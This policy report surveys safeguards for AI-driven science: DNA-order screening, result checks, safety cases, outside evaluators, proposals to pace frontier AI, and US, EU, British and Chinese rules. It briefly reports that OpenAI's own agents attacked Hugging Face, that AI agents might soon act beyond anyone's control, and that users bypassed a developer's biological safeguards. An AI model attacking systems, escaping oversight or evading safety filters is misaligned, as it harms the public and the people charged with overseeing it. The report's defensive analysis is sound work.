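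Managed access comes too late for models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall them. It can also shut out scientists without a well-known employer, many of them in poorer countries. King, who worries about both misuse and the concentration of scientific power, suggests applying controls to dangerous capabilities and users rather than whole fields. That would leave most biologists unaffected, but somebody would still have to decide which capabilities are dangerous.

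Developers can instead keep a model from learning the most hazardous material. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its model of DNA. In February 2026, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues proposed in *Science* that biological data should have five security levels, based on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, but scientists could use the most sensitive data, such as new measurements of what makes a virus more transmissible, only inside secure computing systems.

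There is some evidence that this works for language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of a model's training data. The model resisted considerable efforts to teach it the material afterwards, and its other abilities hardly suffered. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. Specialised biology models may be easier to retrain, since other researchers restored some of Evo 2's missing ability by training it on virus data. The limits would also slow vaccine researchers, who need models that understand viruses and would have to apply for access, which probably means waiting days or weeks.

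Anyone who wants to turn a design into a living thing usually has to buy DNA. In synthesis screening, the supplier's software compares each order with known dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and asks the customer to show a legitimate purpose, and the supplier ships the DNA or refuses. An ordinary order passes in minutes, while a flagged one might take several days. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed requiring federally funded institutions to buy from suppliers that screen, and having suppliers share information about suspicious customers.

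AI design tools make screening harder because they can produce a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested this in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. They used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, without making any of them, and ran the sequences through four screening programs. One program missed more than three-quarters of the variants. After developers updated their software, the programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. These results suggest that screening can cope with the designs of 2025 if suppliers keep it up to date. The programs still missed about 3% of those variants, which is a reason to check customers as well as sequences.

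A larger weakness is that suppliers may screen carelessly or not at all. In 2023 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Better software would not help much if customers could order from a careless supplier instead, so a rule covering every supplier seems more urgent than better detection.

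### Checks on results

False results need different safeguards, and most of these cost time only when the stakes are high.

An AI scientist can report an estimate of its uncertainty. King wants the estimate to include doubts about the instrument, the sample and the choice of analysis as well as ordinary chance. Over time, anyone can check whether about 90% of the claims the system rated 90% likely turned out to be true. The extra computing usually takes minutes or hours. The estimate can still mislead if the system doesn't report how many ideas it tried. An agent that tests 10,000 patterns in pure noise, using the usual 5% threshold, will find about 500 that look real. The remedy is to count every test the agent ran and use fresh data to confirm the patterns that passed.

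Other scientists also need a record detailed enough to repeat the work. King quotes a yeast protocol with the instruction to grow cells "with shaking overnight", which could mean 12 hours or 24, at 20 revolutions a minute or 400. An AI scientist that controls the shaker can record the exact values without delaying anyone. Mo proposes that papers also state the model version, the instructions and the settings. But if a company changes or retires the model, nobody outside the company can run the old version again. Mo suggests that companies keep old versions available and that researchers run an analysis several times and report how much the answers vary.

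Proof-checking software such as Lean removes doubt about the reasoning in a mathematical proof. Similar software can check a robot's program for impossible schedules or unsafe sequences before it runs. Someone must first translate the problem into formal language, which may take longer than solving it, and a proof about a chemical reaction is only as reliable as its assumptions about the chemicals.

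The strongest check on an experiment is for an independent group to repeat it with different equipment. King describes a project in which Eve, a robot he and his colleagues built for drug research, tested claims from breast cancer papers. The project found good evidence that 43 claims were repeatable under the same conditions, but only 22 held up when the team or the cells changed, a difference that a laboratory repeating its own experiment would have missed.

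Replication is also the slowest of these checks, and scientists get little credit for it. King proposes having robots do much more of it. Two robots with the same software fault would produce the same wrong result, so the second laboratory should use different machines and programs.

To reduce review time, Mo proposes checking results in three tiers. Software checks everything, people inspect a random sample and anything the software flags, and experts fully review high-stakes claims. Suppose an AI scientist produces 1,000 results and a full review of each takes 20 hours. Reviewing them all would take 20,000 hours. Spending two hours on each of 50 sampled results and 20 hours on each of the ten most important would take 300. Reviewers will miss some errors among the other 940, so any result that could hurt people if wrong should get a full expert review.

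### Safety cases, evaluators and public scrutiny

Other proposals apply to whole laboratories and companies. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). The operator of an autonomous laboratory would name the outcomes it has to prevent, such as a toxic release, and then argue that the system cannot cause them or that outside controls would stop it. An independent reviewer would look for flaws in the argument before the laboratory opened. The work might take months, but engineers can do most of it while they build the laboratory.

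A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that engineers preparing its safety case had assumed that a plane with such a long record must be safe, and had missed the design flaw that probably caused the fire. Reviewers assigned to look for flaws are more likely to find one like this.

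AI companies could also give such reviewers permanent access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators the same access as its employees, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, including during training, and report incidents. By comparison, METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Embedded evaluators work alongside the staff, so they add little delay unless they find a problem.

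Evaluators may go easy on a company that chooses and pays them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed rules that would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer and set up a rating and assignment system to keep companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. A bill in the US Congress would require developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions are adequate and recommend changes. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* points out that the bill doesn't force developers to follow the auditors' recommendations. Publishing the recommendations would at least make them embarrassing to ignore.

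Anthropic's proposed rules would also make developers report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Reports let other laboratories fix a fault before it hurts them, and they don't delay research. The deadline is too long to help with an incident in progress, since the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. People may also hide mistakes that could get them punished. Aviation has partly solved this problem with a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, in which pilots report their own errors and near misses. The regulator generally doesn't fine them for mistakes they report promptly. AI-enabled science would benefit from a similar system, because near misses are much more common than accidents.

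Evaluators can judge whether a programme's work is safe, but not whether it is worth doing. King argues that an AI scientist should not decide alone which goals are socially desirable, and that affected communities should help choose them. He suggests public consultation, patients on review panels and a right to appeal. These measures address the worry that companies will direct AI towards profitable products and governments will direct it towards military power.

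Public involvement can be slow, and it may favour people with time to attend meetings. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was worried about Harvard University's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory. It halted the riskier experiments and asked a board of mostly non-scientists to study them. After about seven months, the council let the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the national ones. A programme can avoid most of this delay by consulting people while it sets its goals, instead of after it has chosen the projects.

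### Slowing the development of AI

Since July 2026, many people in the AI industry have called for ways to slow the development of the models themselves. A slowdown would give scientists more time to test one general-purpose AI scientist before a more capable one replaced it. It would also delay any discoveries the more capable one might make.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. Willison (2026) names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that they asked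 for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Their request therefore doesn't slow research, but they didn't specify what would have to happen before anyone used the tools.

The employees wanted a government to help because a company that slows down alone loses ground, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree on a pace among themselves. Such an agreement wouldn't have to wait for Congress, but rivals who agree to limit their products may break competition law.

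In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for progress to slow immediately. He has a personal reason to worry about delay, since his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. But he argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and he fears a worse version of the Hugging Face attack. He warned that within six to 12 months, AI agents beyond anyone's control could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan starts with the embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and afterward their governments would seek an agreement with other governments, including China's. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

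Under the break-even rule, the case for slowing AI seems to depend on a larger disaster than the one he describes. Suppose that slowing AI by a year costs $1 trillion in lost benefits. If an attack would do $500 billion of damage, the slowdown isn't worth that cost even if it is certain to prevent the attack. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than one percentage point. The case for slowing AI therefore depends mainly on whether such a catastrophe is plausible.

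Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front has an interest in a rule that keeps everyone in place. That is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Amodei seems partly to accept this. On 30 November he published a second essay with principles for legislation, including a legal speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

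The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, told Axios that this would give society "more time to prepare" (Axios' *First look*). The group's *How to pace the US frontier* is a separate proposal for the United States. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the leading models. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models instead of training new ones. Scientists could then keep using the AI they had.

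#### Whether anyone could verify a slowdown

A common objection is that a country could agree to slow down and then cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the AI 2040 plan would prevent this. Its author contributed some of the plan's text, so he is not an independent judge. The steps are:

1. The two governments control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
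2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by finding large data centres, which are hard to hide.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can monitor what the other is doing.
4. They set a limit on how capable AI may become, and raise it together as safety work progresses.

The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. The planners estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If inspectors found only 90%, the hidden share would be nearly seven times as large. If the time needed shrank in proportion, a decade would become about 18 months.

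The planners also worry about going too slowly. The longer an agreement lasts, the more likely it is to collapse, as several arms control treaties have. Better chips and methods would also eventually let someone build a dangerous system on equipment too small for inspectors to find. Such a slowdown could therefore last a decade or two but not indefinitely.

#### Whether a slowdown rewards those who ignore it

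Inspection can't settle what each side gets from the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan would attract China by letting its companies catch up, which Washington would refuse. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's plan would look that way too, because he also wants to keep advanced chips from China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly, and that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

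Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead will last, so the United States needs an agreement with China in any case. In his view, the United States should pause first to show that it is serious. If China refuses to cooperate, the United States should resume, but only as fast as it must to stay ahead. This answers part of the objection, since a short pause would use up only some of the lead. But Lifland also concedes that a long slowdown by one country would not work. A long slowdown depends more on what a rival does than any other proposed safeguard does.

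### Speeding up defences first

Governments can also change the order in which discoveries arrive without slowing research as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 and called it "differential technological development". The Institute for Progress makes a similar case today. A funder would put extra money and computing power into protective technologies so that these are ready before the dangers they address. Defenses against epidemics could include sensors that detect new viruses in sewage, cleaner indoor air and vaccines that work on whole families of viruses. Software could protect against attacks by AI agents by finding and repairing flaws before anyone exploits them. An AI company can help by giving defenders a new model some weeks before releasing it to everyone.

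Defences reduce the harm a disaster would do, so there is less to gain from other safeguards that make one less likely. In the earlier virus example, an epidemic would cost $5 trillion. If the chance of one is 1%, defences that halve the damage are worth $25 billion on average, and they don't delay any research. Without them, the five-week review was worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. With them, the threshold rises to 0.4, so officials could reasonably drop a review that was barely worthwhile before. This gives people who mainly want faster science a good reason to pay for defences.

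The case for this approach also holds up under competition with China, because a country that cleans the air in its hospitals is safer whether or not its rival does the same.

Its main weakness is that attackers can act on a discovery much sooner than defenders. A better air filter protects few people until builders have installed it in thousands of buildings, while a single group might misuse a discovery as soon as it appeared. Some defensive research is also dual-use, because scientists who want a vaccine against a future virus may be tempted to create the virus. Funders can avoid much of this risk by choosing defences that work without knowing the threat, such as clean air and protective masks. But these defences still take years to build, and a programme that relied on them alone would leave people exposed in the meantime.

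### A protein-design project from start to finish

The measures are easier to compare when applied to a single project. In this invented example, a university team wants an AI scientist to design a protein that neutralises a toxin in snake venom. The World Health Organization estimates that snakebite kills roughly 80,000 to 140,000 people a year, so delay could mean more deaths. The project is also mildly dual-use, because the team needs some of the toxin to test its designs.

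| Stage | Safeguard | Working days it takes | Working days it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The team consults doctors and patients where snakebite is common | 20 | 0: the funder is reviewing the grant |
| Getting the design model | The developer vets the team | 5 | 0: also during the grant review |
| Designing proteins | Software limits the agent's actions and logs them | Almost none | 0 |
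| Ordering DNA for the designs | The supplier screens the sequences | Almost none | 0 |
| Ordering DNA for the toxin | The supplier flags the order and checks the team's purpose | 3 | 0: the team orders it a week early |
| Testing with robots | A biologist approves the whole batch of tests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moving to animal tests | A second laboratory repeats the best results | 20 | 20 |

If the team did everything in sequence, the safeguards would take 48.5 working days. Planning ahead cuts the delay to 20.5 days, nearly all of it for the replication. The toxin order adds no delay because the team knows from the start which toxin it needs and can order the DNA before the AI has designed anything.

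Replication could also save more time than it takes. Suppose one promising result in four is false, and each false one would waste six months of animal work. A second laboratory that caught them all would save an average of about six and a half weeks per result and add four weeks of waiting. If fewer than about one in seven results were false, replication would take more time than it saved, though it would still spare some animals and money.

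The project also faces delays that no safeguard causes. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI-designed medicine still has to go through staged testing, which can last a decade. The 20.5 days are less than 1% of that decade. A pause on new frontier models would not stop this team, because it could keep using its current design model. The team would lose only whatever a better model might have added.

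The table would look quite different if the team were changing how a virus spreads. The developer might refuse access to the model, the supplier might refuse the order, and a review board would have to examine the experiments before they began. The project might wait months at several stages.

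## Safeguards the programmes have now

An American team that wanted to change how a virus spreads would need several approvals if it used federal money, but far fewer if it used private money, unless the virus was on the government's list of dangerous agents. A Genesis team designing magnets would mostly face security checks and ordinary laboratory rules. Today's safeguards therefore depend on who pays for the work as well as on how dangerous it is.

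### What the Genesis order requires

Most of the safeguards in the executive order protect the programme's data and computers. The order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the energy secretary to run the platform in line with federal cybersecurity standards and rules on classified information and supply-chain security. Outside collaborators must also comply with privacy rules and with export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. The energy department must vet everyone who seeks access, using "the highest standards".

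These measures should help against spies, thieves and some malicious users. They would do little to stop an approved chemist's robot from heating a sealed vessel. The word "safety" does not appear in the order, although two of its clauses could help with it. The secretary's review of robotic laboratories had to cover the "technical and operational standards needed", which could include safety standards for robots. The secretary also had to plan how to track where the mission's data came from, which would make false results easier to trace.

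The secretary's annual report to the president must cover six matters:

- whether the platform works and what it can do;
- how far the laboratories and other partners share computers, data and facilities;
- who uses the platform, including students, and how they are trained;
- research results;
- partnerships with companies;
- any further powers or help that the mission needs.

The list does not include accidents, misuse or retracted results. The secretary could mention a safety problem under its last heading but doesn't have to. Officials tend to collect the figures they must report, so the president will probably learn how many papers the mission produced but may never learn how many experiments nearly went wrong.

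The Department of Energy already requires its laboratories to report accidents through a separate system, and the order leaves existing law in place. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, points out that an executive order cannot create new legal authority. Trump could not have used the order to repeal a safety law either. But by its own terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If the department vetted users carelessly, a member of the public could not use the order to make it do better.

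### What the Department of Energy has done since

Gil described the department's security testing in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). One team uses AI to attack the mission's systems, another uses AI to defend them, and both learn from the result. He said the department had worked this way "from day one". This looks like a real safeguard, and a useful one after the attack on Hugging Face, but the attackers in that case were OpenAI's own agents. A platform that gives agents to hundreds of teams also has to treat those agents as possible intruders, and it is unclear from Gil's description whether this one does.

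The Energy Department showed the Genesis Mission platform in a recorded video in July 2026, about a month before its deadline. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, researchers sign in with an identity from their own institution, choose an AI model and start work without waiting for their employer to buy access. This speeds up research without making it less safe, since purchasing paperwork doesn't prevent accidents.

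Signing in this way establishes who someone is. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's design for managed access would also require the developer to ask what the person wants the tool for. The Department of Energy knows roughly what its grant-holders want to do, because it reviewed their proposals. It will know less about later users if it opens parts of the platform to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies", as it promises on its *Genesis Mission* website. Users can also connect tools they have built themselves, which gives an agent more ways to do something nobody planned.

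The Genesis Mission website describes the mission as "AI for discovery, not automation" and says that scientists will validate new quantum algorithms, but it also describes future autonomous laboratories that would compress years of materials research. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the agencies that joined in July added their own challenges, including autonomous experiments in biology and the use of AI agents to design weapons components. A promise that scientists will validate results is a weak safeguard in these fields until someone decides how many results each scientist can check.

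Gil has also called himself "responsible and accountable for the success of the mission". That makes him answerable for its results, which is more than many programmes offer. The kind of responsibility map King proposes would also name the person who has to answer for an accident.

The grant announcements show little sign of safety conditions. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the AI agents, advanced models and supercomputer time that the 278 teams will receive, but doesn't mention conditions for using them safely. ExecutiveGov's account of the October awards doesn't mention any either, although two of the projects concern enzyme design and the structure of RNA. This is weak evidence that the conditions don't exist, because press releases rarely describe grant terms and the department negotiates with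 each team before paying it.

The secretary had to send the first annual report to the president by 24 November 2026 but doesn't have to publish it. That week, Gil's office publicised a progress report for the mission's anniversary. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (Black Engineer, 2026) lists funding, research teams, fellowships and corporate partners as the year's achievements. In his anniversary interview with FedScoop, Gil talked about money, data and ageing instruments. Outsiders will have to ask whether the mission has had any accidents or serious errors.

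### American rules for dangerous biology

The United States has no general law on the safety of biological research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the only safety rules for this research with enforceable legal penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers listed pathogens and toxins. Other research falls under a mix of federal law, guidance and self-regulation.

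On 5 May 2025, six months before he launched Genesis, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. He suspended federal funding for gain-of-function work that might be dangerous and told his science office to replace two policies from 2024. New rules on screening DNA orders were due in August 2025, and a new policy on dual-use and enhanced pathogens was due in September. He also asked for a strategy to govern risky research without federal funding.

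All three were unfinished when Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote in December 2025. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still could not determine the status of the two replacement policies. The White House issued the pathogen policy on 20 July, more than ten months late, and the screening policy on 5 November, 15 months late. For research without federal money, the July policy provides only for a working group to explore further action.

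The department showed its platform early, while the White House issued the biological rules late. Critics could reasonably call this a sign of priorities, but different offices did the work, and a rule for every agency is harder to produce than a demonstration video. The delay to the screening rules left careless DNA suppliers free to carry on as before, whereas the delay to the pathogen policy kept the suspension of funding in force and held up research that might have been safe. The administration has hurried AI and restrained virology at the same time, which doesn't fit the idea that racing makes a government drop every safeguard.

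#### The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

Under the July policy, the United States Government (2026) will not fund research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways if the result could seriously harm society. The seven include making it spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are microbes that scientists would build from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

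Work that might produce one of these outcomes can still receive money, after the following steps:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could fall under the policy.
2. If it could, a committee at the scientist's institution helps to analyse the risks and benefits.
3. If a federal agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
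4. An independent federal body reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency.

The federal body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that the policy doesn't apply to them. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

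Under the earlier illustrative figures for virus research, a 90-day delay is worthwhile if the review lowers the chance of an epidemic by at least about half a percentage point. The threshold is lower if the funding agency does its other checks during the delay.

The policy closes part of the responsibility gap by making an identifiable person answerable. It also lets the government punish a scientist for failing to recognise dangerous work that nobody intended. If an AI scientist chose the experiment overnight, the person who signed the form could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a decision they had little control over.

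Some people who want strict rules dislike this version of the policy. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the vague wording could make the policy either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Other critics told Infection Control Today (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026) that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the United States less prepared for an outbreak.

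Forty projects that the government stopped in 2025 remain suspended. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. As in 2014, officials stopped the projects before deciding which were dangerous, and they have not finished setting up the replacement. Funding agencies had until 17 November to give institutions guidance, although another passage of the policy allows them until mid-January 2027. Institutions must also form their committees by then.

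#### Designs on a computer

The ban mostly does not cover AI. Scientists may use federal money to develop and run software that designs new biological agents, provided they do all the work on a computer and involve no country or organisation on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once they propose to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the administration will have a group of federal agencies monitor AI in biology rather than refuse to fund it.

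There is a good case for this choice, because a design cannot infect anybody, many designs would not work, and vaccine researchers need the same software. But someone not covered by the policy can copy a design and try to build it, and the main remaining obstacle is then the DNA supplier.

The November policy requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the sequence. It also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Otherwise, an autonomous laboratory could avoid screening by making its own DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology still has to write the standards and tests for suppliers, so the system will take time to work fully. *Science* reported "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup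 Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

### Research without federal money

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the screening system workable but says its main gap is that a company that takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. The July policy has a similar gap because the government only "strongly" encourages such a company to follow it, though it warns that ignoring the policy may count against later applications for federal money.

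The gap is smaller for universities. An institution that receives any federal life-science funding has to look for dangerous work in all its biology laboratories, including privately funded ones, and report it each year. Private companies and independent institutes are the main exceptions.

Sokhansanj and Arnold raise the case of a private scientist who uses a federal AI model and then does the laboratory work independently. Suppose a start-up with no federal grant gets permission to use a Genesis model, designs a modified virus and makes it in its own building. The department vetted the start-up when it applied for access, but the pathogen policy doesn't bind the start-up's later work, and the select-agent rules apply only if the virus is on the list or closely enough related to a listed agent. The department could close much of this gap itself by requiring users to agree to follow the pathogen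 policy as a condition of access.

Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that American rules could also spread screening abroad. Suppliers in other countries may adopt American standards to keep American customers, even if their governments sign no agreement. This is plausible for large suppliers, which would find it awkward to run two systems, but a small supplier could profit by serving customers who don't want to be screened. Hopkins also recommends enforceable requirements within the United States.

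The Congressional Research Service describes an open letter in which scientists, AI companies and some of the DNA suppliers asked Congress to make screening mandatory. The suppliers have a commercial reason to ask, because screening costs money and a company that screens loses sales to one that doesn't. A rule that covers every supplier would remove that disadvantage. NTI says text for such a law already exists.

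Other bills in Congress address related problems. One would direct the government to set standards for biological data used in AI (S. 4069), another includes protection against the use of AI to develop biological and other weapons (S. 3952), and a third would add engineered biology to the next assessment of biological threats (S. 4363). In September, senators and representatives proposed two more, which would have the federal cybersecurity agency protect biotechnology companies and genetic data from attack, according to the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Congress could also attach safety conditions to Genesis's funding, but its dispute with the White House has mostly been about the amount.

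#### What the AI companies promise

The November policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI design tools. For now, when a scientist asks a commercial model for help with a pathogen, the limits are mainly the developer's own rules. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 that covers biological risks, and offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way round ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Anthropic proposed in June that governments make developers test for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to an agency. Congress has not passed such a law, though California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks.

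In September, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, including regional restrictions. It described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. This shows that determined users can get past the filters and suggests that the filters sometimes block legitimate research. Vetted access for biologists would address both problems better than a stricter filter, because scientists with proper access have less reason to bypass the safeguards.

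The same month, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). They promised internal controls and an outside auditor, which might make a model safer before scientists receive it. But the accord doesn't cover what a laboratory may connect the model to, and nobody can enforce it in court.

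### Whether ordinary laboratory rules are enough

Operators of autonomous laboratories might argue that existing laboratory rules already cover their work. American employers whose staff handle hazardous chemicals on a laboratory scale must have a written safety plan that specifies which procedures need approval in advance. The Department of Energy has safety rules for the contractors that run its national laboratories, and can fine those that break them. Universities that receive federal money for genetic engineering must have a biosafety committee. Select-agent and export rules still apply alongside the July policy, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes. A solvent is equally flammable whether a chemist or a program chose it, so a second set of rules for AI could add paperwork without reducing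 the risk of fire.

This is a good defence of the national laboratories, some of which have handled plutonium for decades. It is weaker elsewhere, partly because the people who wrote the rules had human researchers in mind. The federal chemical standard defines laboratory work by containers that "one person" can handle easily and safely. The July policy requires an institution to re-examine an approved pathogen project at least once a year. With yearly reviews, a team that does 20 experiments a week will do about 1,000 between reviews, and an autonomous laboratory that does 500 a week will do 26,000. The scientist must watch for danger continuously in both cases, but in the second a new experiment would start roughly every 20 minutes, day and night.

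The written statement that starts the process has a similar weakness. A scientist signs it before the project begins, when an AI scientist has not yet chosen most of the experiments. Whether a project has dangerous potential also depends on what experts would expect to happen, and they may not know what to expect from an agent unlike anything in nature.

Officials could fix some of this without separate rules and with little effect on ordinary laboratories. They could require a new review after a set number of experiments as well as after a year, or whenever the software proposes something outside the approved range.

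Existing rules also leave out some people and some harms. Federal workplace safety law doesn't cover employees of state universities unless the state has its own approved plan. No laboratory safety rule deals with false results, which are the best-documented problem with AI scientists.

The next table checks Genesis against the main proposed safeguards. "Not found" means that neither the order nor the department's announcements describe such a requirement, though an internal rule may exist.

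| Safeguard | Status in Genesis |
|---|---|
| Vetting of platform users | Binding on the department |
| Cybersecurity standards | Binding on the department, with regular attack tests |
| Review of dangerous pathogen work | Binding, but agencies are still setting it up |
| Screening of DNA orders | Binding on those with federal life-science funding, but awaiting standards |
| Human approval of hazardous robot steps | Not found as a rule for AI; ordinary safety plans may require it |
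| Logs of what AI agents do | Not found; the order covers only the origin of data |
| Independent check of results | Stated as an aim |
| Safety case or resident outside evaluators | Not found |
| Public reports of AI errors and near misses | Not found |

### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Union has the most detailed AI law, but it exempts much of AI-enabled science. Article 2 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Act therefore does not cover a university that builds software to run its own autonomous laboratory, no matter how hazardous its chemicals are. It does cover a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot, even if many of the customers are scientists, and it requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

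European lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom, and they could point to other laws that cover laboratories. Since 1990 the EU has required a risk assessment for work with genetically modified microbes and, for the more dangerous work, permission from a national authority, regardless of who funds it. Scientists with EU research grants also go through an ethics review that covers possible misuse. The exemption therefore leaves a narrower gap than it seems to, mostly in false results and in accidents with chemicals and robots that lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote older safety laws. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory checks on DNA orders as part of a wider biotechnology law.

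Britain relies on similar laboratory law. Anyone who works with genetically modified microbes must assess the risks and get consent from the authorities for the most dangerous classes of work, whoever funds it. In 2024 the government issued voluntary guidance on DNA screening for suppliers and customers. Its AI Security Institute tests powerful models, but with the agreement of the companies that make them.

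China's 2021 biosecurity law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, and requires organisations to register high- and medium-risk work or get approval for it. Research ethics rules that took effect in December 2023 go further on AI than the American rules. They require an extra expert review before anyone develops highly autonomous decision systems for settings that put people's safety or health at risk. An AI scientist that controlled dangerous equipment might well need this review. But China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply only to services for the public, so they exclude models that researchers use internally, much as the European exemption does.

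| Safeguard | US, federal money | US, private money | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission or notice for risky genetic work | Binding | Binding mainly for listed agents | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Screening of DNA orders | Binding on buyers, awaiting standards | Voluntary | Mostly voluntary, law proposed | Voluntary | Unclear |
| Special rules for AI used only in research | Absent; agencies monitor | Absent | Exempt from the AI Act | Absent | Ethics review for some systems |

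The United States is unusual in tying so many of its biological safeguards to federal money. That worked reasonably well when the government paid for most advanced biology, but works less well when a company can rent an AI scientist and a robotic laboratory by the hour.

Chinese law also requires teams to get permission for risky biology work, whoever funds it. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials enforce this, and a government can exempt its own secret projects. But an American official who wants to drop a biological safeguard because China has none and will not wait would first have to show that China's laws have no effect in practice.
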